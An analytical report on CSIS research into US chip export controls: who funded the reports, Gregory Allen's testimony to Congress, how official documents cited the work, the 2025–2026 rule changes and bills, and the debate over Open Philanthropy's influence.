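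Both camps wanted closer cooperation with allies and more expertise at BIS. CSIS work on the controls continued into 2026, when the news aggregator Agent Scout (2026) described CSIS research on "policy drift". The researchers found that controls introduced for national security were gradually taking on economic aims, while companies struggled to plan investments and allies came under pressure to adopt matching rules. This second-hand summary has too little detail to show whether the researchers sided with Allen or his critics.

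### Who the reports name as funders

| Report | Date | Funding statement on CSIS's web page |
|---|---|---|
| *Choking off China’s Access* | October 2022 | Schmidt Futures |
| *Balancing the Ledger* | After October 2023 | General support to CSIS, no direct sponsorship |
| *Collateral Damage* | 2024 | None |
| *Double-Edged Sword*, first report | October 2024 | Applied Materials and Onto Innovation |
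| *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets* | October 2024 | None |
| *Double-Edged Sword*, second report | November 2024 | Applied Materials and Onto Innovation |
| *The True Impact* | Late 2024 | RAND Corporation |
| *Updated Export Controls* | December 2024 | General support to CSIS, no direct sponsorship |
| *DeepSeek, Huawei* | March 2025 | General support to CSIS, no direct sponsorship |
| *The Limits of Chip Export Controls* | Spring 2025 | None |

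Allen's 2022 report names only one funder, Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. At the time, Allen directed CSIS's AI Governance Project, and SFF's 2023 recommendation was for a project of the same name. SFF's money was therefore very probably meant for his team, although it came too late to pay for that report.

Applied Materials and Onto Innovation make chipmaking equipment, so they stood to gain from the recommendation to limit new controls on that equipment. This is a reason for some caution in reading the two reports they paid for, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. *Balancing the Ledger* made much the same case without a direct sponsor.

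The closest link to Open Philanthropy in these statements is RAND's support for *The True Impact*. RAND could have used some of its general funding from Good Ventures for the CSIS report, but it has many other sources of income, and there is no evidence of which one it used.

"General support" is harder to trace, because it can combine money from many donors. The statements on Allen's last two reports don't mention Wadhwani, even though his gift established the centre that Allen directed. A donor can therefore help pay for CSIS's work without being named in a particular report. None of the ten reports lists Open Philanthropy as a sponsor, but this doesn't rule out that its money helped pay for them.

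## How the research was used in Washington

Congress and its advisers heard from CSIS's best-known chip analyst and cited his work. There is strong evidence that CSIS had access to officials and modest evidence that official documents used its research. There is little evidence that the research changed policy, and no good evidence that any export-control decision depended on it.

### Allen's testimony

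On 13 April 2023, ten days after CSIS launched the Wadhwani centre, Allen testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress every year. He argued in his written testimony, *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, that Washington talked a lot about which technologies to control and too little about whether BIS could enforce the controls.

His evidence came largely from interviews. Current and former BIS staff told him that their main databases crashed routinely and did only a fraction of what they needed. Analysts relied mostly on Google searches and Microsoft Excel. Former officials said that the Russian and Chinese militaries could sometimes set up a shell company within days, while the US government might take years to expose it.

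Allen asked for another $44.6 million a year for BIS. Of this, $25 million a year for five years would pay for better data systems and people to run them. With such a system, analysts might notice, for example, that a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe shared a phone number with a supplier of engines to the Russian military. Better analysis would produce more leads, so he also wanted $18.4 million and 48 posts for enforcement, plus $1.2 million for classified office space. He thought modest spending could make analysts five to ten times as productive, but he showed no calculation for that figure, and the BIS staff he interviewed stood to benefit from a bigger budget.

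On 2 December 2025, Allen, by then a senior adviser at the centre, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025) defended the controls but called their implementation flawed. Allen said China might well have been the first country to build a cluster of a million AI chips if the Biden administration had not blocked chip exports.

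Allen quoted a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, who had called the shortage of chips and computing power the company's most severe problem. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng had said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Allen also pointed to Huawei, which launched a 7-nanometre AI chip in mid-2019, before Nvidia began selling one. The first Trump administration then temporarily cut Huawei off from TSMC, which made the chip.

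In much of the testimony, Allen answered the argument that controls push China to build its own industry. He repeated his point about solar panels and made a similar one about electric cars. Tesla had helped to develop Chinese suppliers for its Shanghai factory, and those suppliers now served its competitors too. These cases show that China can catch up in an industry without export controls, but not that controls would have slowed it down, and Allen was careful not to claim that they certainly would have.

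He also asked the senators to imagine the US selling nuclear submarines to China. China would buy them, copy them and keep supporting its own shipyards, so the sales would not preserve America's lead. The comparison is not very close, because American chip companies pay for research with revenue from a large commercial market, which is central to the critics' argument, and nuclear submarines have no comparable market.

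This time Allen urged governments to stop trying to change China's goals and to make those goals as expensive and complicated as possible to achieve. He did not ask for a particular bill or sum of money. At both hearings he said he was giving his own views, not those of CSIS.

People in Congress and on the Commission wanted to hear from Allen, but the invitations don't show whether his research at CSIS was the reason. Before joining CSIS, he had spent three years at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, where he advised senior officials on China's AI sector. He might have been invited to testify even if he had worked at almost any other think tank.

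### Citations in official documents

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report to Congress, cites Allen in at least four of its 626 endnotes. It cites other CSIS work in at least three more endnotes and in a footnote in the main text.

Two of the four Allen citations are to the same April 2023 article, written with Emily Benson and Margot Putnam, about new Japanese and Dutch export controls. The article is one of six sources for the Commission's statements that the US was using export controls to protect its lead in chips and that the controls had made it harder for China to buy or make advanced chips. The other two Allen citations are to an article on Huawei's new phone and to his 2023 testimony. The other CSIS material covers subjects such as China's stock market for technology companies and its use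 of AI in surveillance.

The Commission therefore used CSIS mostly for factual background. Allen's main request was more money for BIS, and he had made the case to the Commission itself, but none of the chapter's recommendations included it. The Commission's first recommendation was a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task.

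The Commission partly agreed with each side of the main dispute among CSIS authors. Like Allen, it thought the controls had restricted China's access to chips, but it also wrote that they had spurred China's chip industry to develop faster. It cited the Wall Street Journal for the second point instead of the CSIS authors who had made the same argument.

### Whether the work changed policy

Allen's report explaining the October 2022 rules came out after BIS had issued them, so it did not cause them. He could have advised officials privately beforehand, but there is no known record of that.

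Two later CSIS publications also came out after the policies they discuss. Allen's report covered the December 2024 memory-chip controls, and *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland 2026) appeared three days after BIS announced a new rule. Officials already understood the A800 flaw by the end of 2022, so CSIS had less need to alert them to it.

The request for BIS funding is a better candidate, because Allen named a specific sum and said how Congress should divide it. The extra $44.6 million would have raised BIS's budget of just under $200 million by more than a fifth. But in October 2024, a year and a half after his testimony, Allen was still describing a budget of that size and asking Congress for more.

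A later increase in BIS's budget would not by itself show that CSIS had caused it. BIS had its own reasons to want more money, and Congress had another reason to care about enforcement after recently made Western components were found in Russian weapons. An appropriations report that cited CSIS's estimate would be stronger evidence, as would a budget that matched Allen's unusual breakdown of 48 enforcement posts and money for classified offices.

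### Export controls in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, after CSIS had published its main reports, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

A year later the government loosened the limits on AI chip sales to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a rule published on 15 January 2026, set out conditions for licensing some of these sales. The rule caps total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. Sellers must also show that the exports won't divert factory capacity from American orders.

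Allen had access to Congress, but about six weeks after he told senators that denying China advanced chips was the most strategically significant thing the government had done in the AI race, the administration adopted a policy of selling China Nvidia's H200 chips. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the policy would help China develop better AI models and would be hard to enforce.

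Chinese companies could use restricted chips without buying them by renting time on them in foreign data centres. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power over such remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

In November BIS issued a rule that addresses the problem by controlling the hardware. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the computing power goes to companies with a parent based in one of those places.

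The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, summed across all chips serving such customers in one data centre or a linked group. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 on this measure, so the limit equals about 2,400 A100s. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

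BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The unusual authorship makes influence harder to trace, because an analyst with good contacts at BIS may have had none among the people who wrote this rule.

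The announcement mentions no outside research, by CSIS or anyone else, although a citation would be more likely to appear in the rule itself. Allen had identified foreign data centres as a gap in October 2022, but others raised the problem too. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that Chinese AI companies were using cloud services to get around the controls, and the Commission called cloud computing a "key potential workaround" in its 2024 chapter. The idea was so widely known by 2026 that CSIS can't claim much credit for it.

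Congress is also considering tighter limits. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported in July on a move to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed to attach the measures to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

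Another bill, the Chip Security Act, deals with smuggling. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the government a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips had gone somewhere they shouldn't, such as location checks or on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, objected in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the text asks for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which could give a company time to remove incriminating items before the auditors came.

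The bill addresses the enforcement problem Allen described in 2023, but it relies on security checks on chips rather than the larger BIS workforce he requested. He named none of these bills in his December 2025 testimony. Legislation rarely cites research, so committee reports and hearing transcripts would be better places to look for signs of CSIS's influence.

### The criticism of Open Philanthropy's influence

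Since 2023, critics in the press have argued that Open Philanthropy's money shapes AI policy in Washington. Muehlhauser's choice of Nunn and Lugar as a precedent shows that Open Philanthropy hoped to affect policy.

The Commission's 2024 chapter shows how research from a grantee can reach Congress. At least 11 of its notes cite a single Center for Security and Emerging Technology study of military AI purchases. The center is Open Philanthropy's flagship grantee in Washington and has received substantial funding from it. The Commission also cited the center's work on ways to control Chinese access to cloud computing, published in May 2023, more than three years before the government issued its rule. The early publication doesn't prove that the center caused the rule.

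The case is much weaker for CSIS. The two known payments linked to Open Philanthropy, the 2020 planning grant and the later fellowship money, total $163,307, or about 3% of Wadhwani's commitment. Neither has a known connection to chips.

One part of Allen's 2023 testimony to the Commission overlaps in subject with the planning grant, which was for possible projects on AI accidents and technology competition. He warned that a faulty Chinese AI system might report an American attack that wasn't happening and start a war. But he based this warning on his Pentagon work, including a 2021 presentation to Chinese military officials, who refused to discuss the subject. He was still at the Pentagon that year, so he was not on the CSIS staff when Open Philanthropy recommended the grant in September 2020.

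Muehlhauser's statements are also evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy was paying for a particular chip policy. By his account, he had no fixed policy goals in 2020 and still saw arguments on both sides of hardware export controls in 2023. The broader criticism could still hold, because a funder that supports many institutions can affect which questions researchers study without telling them what to conclude.
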